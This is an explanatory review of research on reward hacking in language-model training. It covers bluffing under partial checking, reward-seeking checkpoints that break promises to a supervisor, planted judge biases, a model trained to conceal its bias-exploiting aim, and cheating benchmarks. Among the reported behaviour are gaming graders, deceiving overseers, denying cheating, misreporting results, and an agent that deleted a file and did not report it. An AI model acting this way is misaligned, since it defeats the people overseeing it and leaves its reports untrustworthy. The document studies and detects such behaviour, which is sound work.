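| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 87.6 | 68.9 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 54.6 | 35.4 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by only one point, yet an ordinary leaderboard would still put the copy that always guesses in first place. A penalty of 10 is harder to judge. The cautious copy gave up on about a third of the problems, and judging by the guessing copy's extra right answers, it could probably have solved roughly three quarters of those. That much caution would be a nuisance in homework help, but it is sensible if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, because answering then requires 91% confidence.

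Too large a penalty can also stop a model from answering at all. In a second experiment, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a penalty of 20 led a smaller Qwen model to answer "I don't know" every time. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, then recovered and abstained on only 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning where its limits are. But stopping the run at step 80 would have produced a model that claimed ignorance of puzzles it could solve, which is not honest about its limits either.

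The penalty is also hard to adjust after training. When the team trained one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 points across the range, compared with 34 points between the separately trained copies. Another option is to ask the most cautious copy first and pass each question it declines to a bolder one. This got 90.0% of the math problems right with an average of 1.58 queries, but about 10.0% of the answers were wrong, which undid most of the reduction in errors.

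*TruthRL* (2025) found that rewards that account for uncertainty also help models with 32 billion parameters, although smaller models gained more. It adds that the checker's quality matters as much as the reward's design.

### What predicts a bluff

A penalty for errors only works if the grading program can recognize an error. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward for which only one of two verdicts can be checked. The policy has to decide whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and the grading program can test that. But tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" is rewarded without being checked. The policy is therefore always rewarded for bluffing, which here means calling a buggy function correct.

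Let $b$ be the payment for an unchecked "correct", $r$ the payment for a working counterexample, and $p$ the share of the policy's attempted counterexamples that work. An attempt earns $pr$ on average. In a GRPO group that contains both kinds of answer, training therefore favors the attempt only if

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

One of the models, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, had $p=0.735$ before reinforcement learning. Equal payments give a ratio of 0.735, so the rule predicts that the model will learn to bluff. Suppose both payments are 1, half of the functions are buggy, and the model starts with every verdict right. Its average reward is

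$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.735\approx 0.87$$

If the model learns to call every function correct, its reward rises to 1 even though half of its verdicts are wrong. To prevent this, the reward for a working counterexample has to be at least $1/0.735\approx 1.36$ times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

The same rule applies to abstention. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward in the scheme by Mohamadi and colleagues makes "I don't know" worth $\lambda$ for certain and a right answer worth $1+\lambda$. The ratio is then above 1 when $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is the same confidence threshold as before. Abstaining now earns the guaranteed reward, so a model that collapses stops trying to answer.

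Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings. Four used logic puzzles in which the policy decides whether rules and facts imply a statement. The policy makes an unchecked claim when it answers "derivable" without a valid proof, while to answer "underivable" it must list everything that does follow. Honesty is the share of buggy functions or underivable statements that the policy reports as such. In the abstention setting, it is the share of math problems that the policy tries to answer. A run survives if honesty is at least 60% at the end and collapses if it is 20% or less. The table gives the nearest ratios at which every run collapsed and every run survived.

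| Setting | Starting success rate $p$ | All collapsed at | All survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after training on checked proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after training on checked proofs | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
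| Grade-school math, abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. This is a good result for a rule that has no fitted constants and needs only a measurement made before training. It is less precise than it sounds, because most of the figures in the table come from one or two runs and the range for code is wide. At a ratio of 1.25, honesty in both coding models fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

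Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this early fall to the functions that are correct. Training teaches the policy to answer "correct" on those, and at first it starts giving the same answer on the buggy ones. When they trained the Qwen model on buggy functions alone, honesty was 92% at step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30 the model called every correct function buggy.

Rewarding counterexamples too heavily has a similar effect. Before reinforcement learning, the two coding models recognized 80% and 74% of correct functions. After 100 steps at a ratio of 2, these figures had barely changed. At a ratio of 3, they had fallen to 45% and 52%, although the models caught more than 85% of the bugs. A developer who measured only how often the policy reported a bug would have concluded that it had improved.

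### A race between bluffing and getting better

Some runs survived slightly below a ratio of 1 because the success rate $p$ isn't fixed. Training on checked attempts raises $p$, and the race in the title is between that rise and the disappearance of the attempts. If $p$ rises fast enough, honesty becomes worthwhile before the attempts are gone.

To test the explanation, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting success rate. Like the coin flips in the math experiments, the lottery ignored whether the answer was right. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average rose as the attempts got better. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checker runs survived and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

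The outcome of any single run was less certain. At a ratio of 0.93, only one of two checked runs on the easier logic puzzles survived, although the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps. For the harder puzzles at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction in advance that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with almost 0% for the lottery runs.

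They also found that starting with a large reward for checked answers, then reducing it once the success rate has risen, makes it possible to train at a reward ratio that would normally fail. On the harder puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest at the ratio where direct training had failed.

The word "bluff" implies that the model could still tell derivable statements from underivable ones. To check this, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still ranked derivable statements above underivable ones 92% to 99% of the time, but with its original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable statements as derivable, just as the models now did. The activations still contained information that distinguished the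 two, but the probe can't show that the models internally kept the right verdict while reporting the wrong one.

The experiments used models with up to 3.8 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps. In the logic puzzles, the reward also deliberately gave credit for unproved claims, to imitate code that tests can't fully check. When only valid proofs and lists received credit, the policies stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. The bluffing therefore came from partial checking, which is common in practice, rather than from program-checked rewards in general. A test set that includes known bugs would easily detect the bluffing, but the training reward would not reveal it.

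### Two accounts of what the grader rewards

Even when the reward favors honesty, a policy may be honest either because its developers want honesty or because the grader rewards it. Both kinds of policy behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured this by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

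The researchers began by describing a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. A language model turned such descriptions into thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and papers, and the team trained one copy of the tested model on them. A second copy learned from documents with the roles reversed, so that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted completion. Both copies then did the same task. The measurement is the difference in how often they showed a behavior $f$:

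$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants } f)-R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

In both cases the other party's preference is the opposite of the grader's. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

The procedure's documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, because a model that read about other models breaking promises might imitate them. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would have been much easier, but models can recognize such a statement as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. Two opposing parties are necessary because, in early trials, models that had learned what one party wanted often inferred that everyone else wanted it too.

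The team applied the method to checkpoints, saved versions of a model, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only to improve capabilities. In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gets a coding task it can complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

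| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents, so the account of a ruthless grader didn't teach it to break promises. The opposite account did change its behavior, even though that account also said that the leadership preferred a finished task. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, possibly because both discuss honesty at length.

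In one run the team chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the leadership's demand for honesty, then concluded that the grade would depend on unit tests. It continued, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The model made the promise and used the tool anyway. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, the late checkpoint again responded much more strongly to the documents than the early one did.

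Another experiment makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. The researchers repeated the procedure with matters of taste in Python, such as single or double quotes, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the average gap grew over training in every pairing that included the grader, but changed comparatively little in the pairings that didn't. If later checkpoints were just more impressionable, all of the gaps should have grown. But the increase was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

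The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the team knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On one style choice, this version's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

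### Why a high honesty score can mislead

The promise test can rank the two o3 checkpoints in either order, depending on what they have learned about the grader, which an honesty score doesn't show. If both have learned that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint keeps its promise 91% of the time and the early one 76%, so training seems to have made the model more honest. If both have learned that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint keeps its promise 13% of the time and the early one 60%.

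Tests of honesty are often easy to recognize. A scenario with a supervisor, a forbidden tool and a tempting shortcut looks like a test of whether the model will take the shortcut. A reward-seeking model that recognizes it will behave well, and the score will reflect knowledge of the test as much as any general tendency to be honest. Suppose the late checkpoint expects honesty to pay in a share $q$ of the situations it meets, and completion to pay in the rest. It then keeps

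$$0.91\,q+0.13\,(1-q)$$

of its promises. On a test that it always recognizes, this is 91%. If it expects honesty to pay in only half of the situations it meets at work, the figure is 52%. The shares are invented, but they show why adding more questions of the same kind to an honesty test wouldn't help. Coverage has to include situations in which the model expects dishonesty to pay or expects nobody to check. The sycophancy tests that companies adopted after the GPT-4o update could have the same weakness if models learn to recognize them.

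### Checkpoints without safety training

The o3 checkpoints had gone through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. The 87% therefore shows what one stage of training can produce before developers try to correct it, and doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released or any other finished chatbot.

Safety training could have made the late checkpoint depend less on the grader. It could also have taught the model that graders reward honesty in more situations, which would raise its honesty scores just as well without reducing that dependence. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility, citing earlier work in which training against deceptive behavior generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They didn't apply their method to a safety-trained version of o3, which would have been the most direct test.

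Reward-seeking grew during this reinforcement learning, but the evidence doesn't show that it grew because the rewards graded only results. The evidence comes from a single run of one model family, with no parallel run using a different kind of reward. The tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways the team didn't measure. A small gap in another model would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and even then the models didn't always recall the documents during a task.

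Finished models also seem to keep track of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness alone is not reward-seeking, since a model can represent what the grader rewards and still do what the user asked.

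## Which measurements detected the exploitation

Højmark and colleagues had to retrain two copies of each checkpoint to learn what its honesty depended on. Liu and colleagues discovered their chatbot's refusals by reading 100 answers. The table compares these two methods and nine others across the eight cases. A measurement *warned* if it exposed the problem or got worse as quality fell, was *silent* if it hardly changed, and *misled* if it improved, suggesting that quality had too.

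The short names in the table refer to the experiments with a gold model, the math training with random rewards, the two judges with equal benchmark scores, the hurried human raters, the GPT-4o update, the chatbot that refused requests, the medical and science models trained on checklists, and the honesty experiments. "Simulated users" refers to the experiment that accompanied the GPT-4o case. If a row leaves out a case, the measurement didn't apply or the researchers didn't report it.

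| Measurement | Warned | Silent | Misled | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Never | – | Gold model, two judges, hurried raters, refusals, checklists, honesty | None | Anything the reward overrates |
| Checkable benchmarks | Two judges (averaged with chat tests), gold model (one habit of two) | Hurried raters, GPT-4o, honesty | Random rewards | Low | Exploits that leave answers correct |
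| Reward model benchmarks | Checklists (weak judge) | Gold model, two judges, refusals | – | Low, with no training run | Answers that only appear during training |
| Judged chat benchmarks | Two judges (averaged with checkable tests), checklists (weak judge, slightly) | GPT-4o | Refusals, checklists (strong judge) | About $20 for one run of Arena-Hard | Flaws that judges share |
| Human approval | Gold model (summaries) | – | Hurried raters, GPT-4o | Almost nothing for thumbs, 150 hours for the rater study | What people enjoy or can't check |
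| Independent panel or reference evaluator | Gold model, checklists (weak judge) | – | Refusals, checklists (strong judge, with rubrics) | Strong models grade every answer | Shared errors and missing criteria |
| Rubric-free comparison | Checklists | – | – | Three models judge 500 pairs twice | The judges' taste in length |
| Targeted honesty and sycophancy tests | Gold model (made-up names), honesty (unanswerable questions) | Simulated users (false bookings) | Simulated users (added safety data), honesty (if the model expects honesty to pay) | Low once someone has written them | Other forms of the behavior, and models that recognize the test |
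| Self-internalization gap | Checklists (weak judge) | Checklists (strong judge) | – | Low, using only the policy's probabilities | A bad rubric |
| Changed beliefs about the grader | Honesty | – | – | Two retrained copies of each checkpoint | Whether the answers are any good |
| Reading samples | Refusals, gold model (summaries), GPT-4o (vaguely) | – | – | A few hours per 100 answers | Rare exploits and errors that only experts notice |

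The training reward never detected the exploitation, because each policy had learned to raise it. Several other measurements detected it in one case but were misleading in another, often because the evaluator shared the flaw that the policy exploited. Combining two measurements sometimes helped more than improving either one. For example, the hurried raters' approval was misleading until the researchers compared it with the answer key.

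The table probably makes detection look easier than it is. Researchers can only report exploits that some measurement detected, so the table leaves out any that every measurement missed. Rubric-free comparison missed no exploits in the table, partly because only one case used it. A fairer test is to plant a known exploit and see which methods find it.

### Biases planted in a judge

The researchers behind *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this in June 2026. Wang and colleagues used two copies of the same Qwen model as judges. One graded answers with a rubric, and the other only checked for a planted feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was rewarded with

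$$J_{\text{rubric}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The team tried four features (particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format) on both instruction-following and medical tasks. Exploitation began, by their definition, when the two scores had drifted apart and the feature had also become common in the highest-scoring answers.

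| Tasks | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Friendly closings | Never | – |
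| Medical | Three-part format | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each set of tasks, policies found a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers that contained it. This pattern is only a correlation across six runs.

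A trial run of 400 steps would have made the judge's preference for self-praise look harmless. In two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the bias, although the judge gave self-praise the same bonus. The team suspects that the policy produced self-praise too rarely in those runs and would have needed more time to exploit the bias. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound.

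The team also trained policies without any planted bias. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge. The policy that learned to use the favored words scored 44.4, and the one that learned to use the favored closings scored 43.2. A developer making only the usual before-and-after comparison would have seen two small gains and missed the loss of 3 to 4 points that the biases caused.

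Arena-Hard didn't detect the self-praise that one policy learned on the instruction-following tasks. That policy scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias. IFBench, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, detected the problem better in this case. The self-praising policy scored 23.7 on it, compared with 33.3 for the other policy, perhaps because learning to praise itself made it worse at following instructions.

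### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues then had an AI agent search the logs of the six exploited runs. It could see the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed which habit had become more common, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when the increase began.

The agent flagged all six runs, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed all three medical runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help. The monitor evaluated each step separately, so it couldn't detect that a harmless-looking closing phrase had spread to most answers.

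An audit by the specialized agent cost about 5 cents, a negligible amount compared with the cost of a training run. But the test only included runs in which the policy had exploited the reward, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent's explanations were less reliable than its alarms. One version identified when the medical self-praise began to within a step, but attributed the problem to a formatting template. The planted habits were easy to count once the agent had identified them, but a gradual shift toward agreeing with users might be much harder to find.

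### Predicting the first exploit

An audit of the logs can find an exploit only after training has begun. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November 2026, predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first. Its experiments use judges of math answers, and some of these judges accept answers with no content, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

A policy can only learn such a trick if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The paper therefore calculates each trick's *exposure*, the expected number of times it earns a reward in one training step:

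$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of answers that use the trick, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. In one experiment the judge accepted one trick 61% of the time and another 90% of the time. Suppose the policy uses them in 2% and 0.5% of its answers, and there are 256 answers per step. The exposures are

$$256\times 0.02\times 0.61\approx 3.1,\qquad 256\times 0.005\times 0.90\approx 1.2$$

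A developer who tested only the judge would worry more about the second trick, but the policy should learn the first one sooner.

The researchers tested this with a small Qwen policy, seven judges and 14 kinds of trick. The original policy almost never used the tricks (19 times in about 175,000 answers), so they added examples to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. Policies exploited their judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the one that the policy used most often came first in only 2.

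The judges' accuracy was also a poor guide to whether policies would exploit them. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the 93.3%-accurate model it was built from in only one of three.

All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The likely reason is that GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

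$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage is about 1.9 at $q=0.2$, which is typical of the hard problems, and about 0.7 at $q=0.64$, which is typical of the easy ones. When most honest attempts fail, an accepted trick has a larger advantage, so training reinforces it more strongly. A developer who tests a judge only on easy problems could therefore miss the danger.

Blocking a single trick did little to prevent exploitation. Before repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one trick, the team recorded which of the other tricks they expected to appear first. Three of the four predictions were right. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick that had originally dominated, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

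The forecast requires only 4,000 sample answers from the policy, about 5% of what one run generates, and the researchers' audits took about 12 hours in total on a single graphics processor. But the forecast covers only tricks on the developer's list, so it would not have predicted the invented policies that fooled Liu and colleagues' judges. It also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a different trick later took over.

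For advice, a developer would need a measure other than how often a judge accepts a wrong answer, such as how much the judge's score rises when flattery is added to existing advice. The developer could then count how often the policy already flatters. The paper doesn't test this version, which might be easier in one respect because chatbots flatter people far more often than they answer with a lone brace.

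### A model trained to hide its aim

Another approach is to question the trained model. Anthropic tested this by having four teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit reward model biases and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

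Researchers first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for movie recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that catered to many of these biases. Llama also began to exploit five biases that they had left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal this aim.

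The team had another language model try to extract a confession through conversation alone (black-box red-teaming). This often worked before the final stage of training. Afterward, the confession rate was close to zero, even when the questioner knew the biases or could write the beginning of the model's reply. Two less direct methods also failed: having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and having it continue a text about "the assistant". With Anthropic's original model, these had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

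The final stage made the model deny its aim, but the biases remained visible in its answers, which still included odd decimals and movie recommendations. Counting such habits would therefore work better than asking the model about them, provided that someone recognizes them as suspicious. A reader might, for example, see a country's population in parentheses as a sign of thoroughness.

The researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates its activations into recurring features. One feature was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases. This is encouraging because the company Goodfire built the autoencoder for the ordinary Llama model, without access to the altered one. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew which biases to look for. They don't know whether the feature would have helped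 an audit team.

The experiment shows that questioning can fail, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces a model that hides what it has learned. Finished models do sometimes deny cheating. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

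### The December report on cheating

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026.

The tracker's reward hacking test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using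 and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is considerable, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but it is far too small to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. The seven best-ranked models are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. These results are good evidence that some models now cheat much less in these scenarios, though they can't show which part of the models' training is responsible.

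The test is much less informative about advice, honesty in conversation or tone. An agent that cheats on a computer task usually leaves evidence, such as an edited test file. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems. Flattery is harder to detect because it leaves no edited file, and people may disagree about whether a warm reply went too far.

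Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately from reward hacking. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative tactics). These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show whether the model is more prone to flattery or to cheating. A developer also can't infer either percentage from the reward hacking score.

Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one artificial test scenario, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers only that scenario, and peralice calls the work "very tentative", so it can't be used to correct Gray Swan's figures,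 but it is a reason to doubt that the same rates would hold in everyday use.

Even among agent tasks, results depend on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test, but on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Opus cheated about three times as often as Fable. While checking the results, peralice at first thought that the graders had wrongly accused Fable of cheating, because Fable had misreported the numbers its code used. Anyone reading samples needs to check what the model did, because its own account may be false.

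### What a training report should publish

The cases and the three additional methods suggest seven things that a report on a trained chatbot should include:

1. The source of every reward and the grader of every score, including whether one of them learned from the other. Readers need this to judge whether a benchmark is independent. The refusing chatbot did well with a judge that had played no part in its training but came from the same developer as the reference judge.
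2. Scores from several points in training, shown next to the reward. A policy can pass its peak and still finish above its starting score.
3. Separate results for each task, with checkable and judged tests kept apart. An average can hide a large loss behind gains elsewhere.
4. At least one control run, either with random rewards or without the reward component under suspicion. Two of the planted biases in medicine looked harmless until the researchers compared those policies with one trained without a planted bias.
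5. Tests for failures that the reward might encourage, such as flattery, invented facts and answers to impossible questions. The report should also state whether training used the same prompts or grader, because a score that was part of the reward is no longer an independent check.
6. A comparison by people or judges who don't use the training rubric, along with the length of the answers. A rubric can't reveal a problem that it leaves out.
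7. About 100 random prompts with full answers from before and after training, plus some of the answers with the highest rewards. These should include the exact inputs that the policy and the judge received. Outsiders may notice a strange habit that the developers never thought to count, or missing information like the story that Wen and colleagues' reward models never saw.

No experiment has tested whether publishing all this would prevent bad releases, but it would at least let readers tell whether a developer had looked for flattery and found none, or had never looked.

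### Costs and training to the test

In such a report, cost is not a good reason for developers to omit information they already have, such as the source of a reward or the score on each task. Reading 100 answers takes a few hours, and auditing a set of training logs may cost only a few cents. Control runs and human studies are more expensive. For example, repeating one of Liu and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge would take about 7,700 processor hours.

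A control with a smaller model or fewer steps would use less compute, but it could miss exploits that take a long time to appear, as planted self-praise did. The amount of testing should therefore depend on how many people will use the model. For a small research model, checking intermediate scores and carefully reading the answers may be enough. A company that updates a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people can afford a second training run and paid raters.

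Published tests can also become training targets, either because developers optimize for them or because the questions end up in training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent the second problem. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions and requires them to trust the tester. It also doesn't stop a model from recognizing an unfamiliar scenario as a test. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and retired questions while keeping the current ones private and replacing them regularly.

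Developers who train a model on a test need a different test to check the result. Training on a test can still be reasonable. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5, and this may well have reduced flattery.

Training against an audit is riskier. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model not to confess, it stopped confessing but kept exploiting the biases. If an audit finds that a chatbot flatters its users, the developer should fix the judge or rubric that rewarded the flattery and keep the audit out of the reward.
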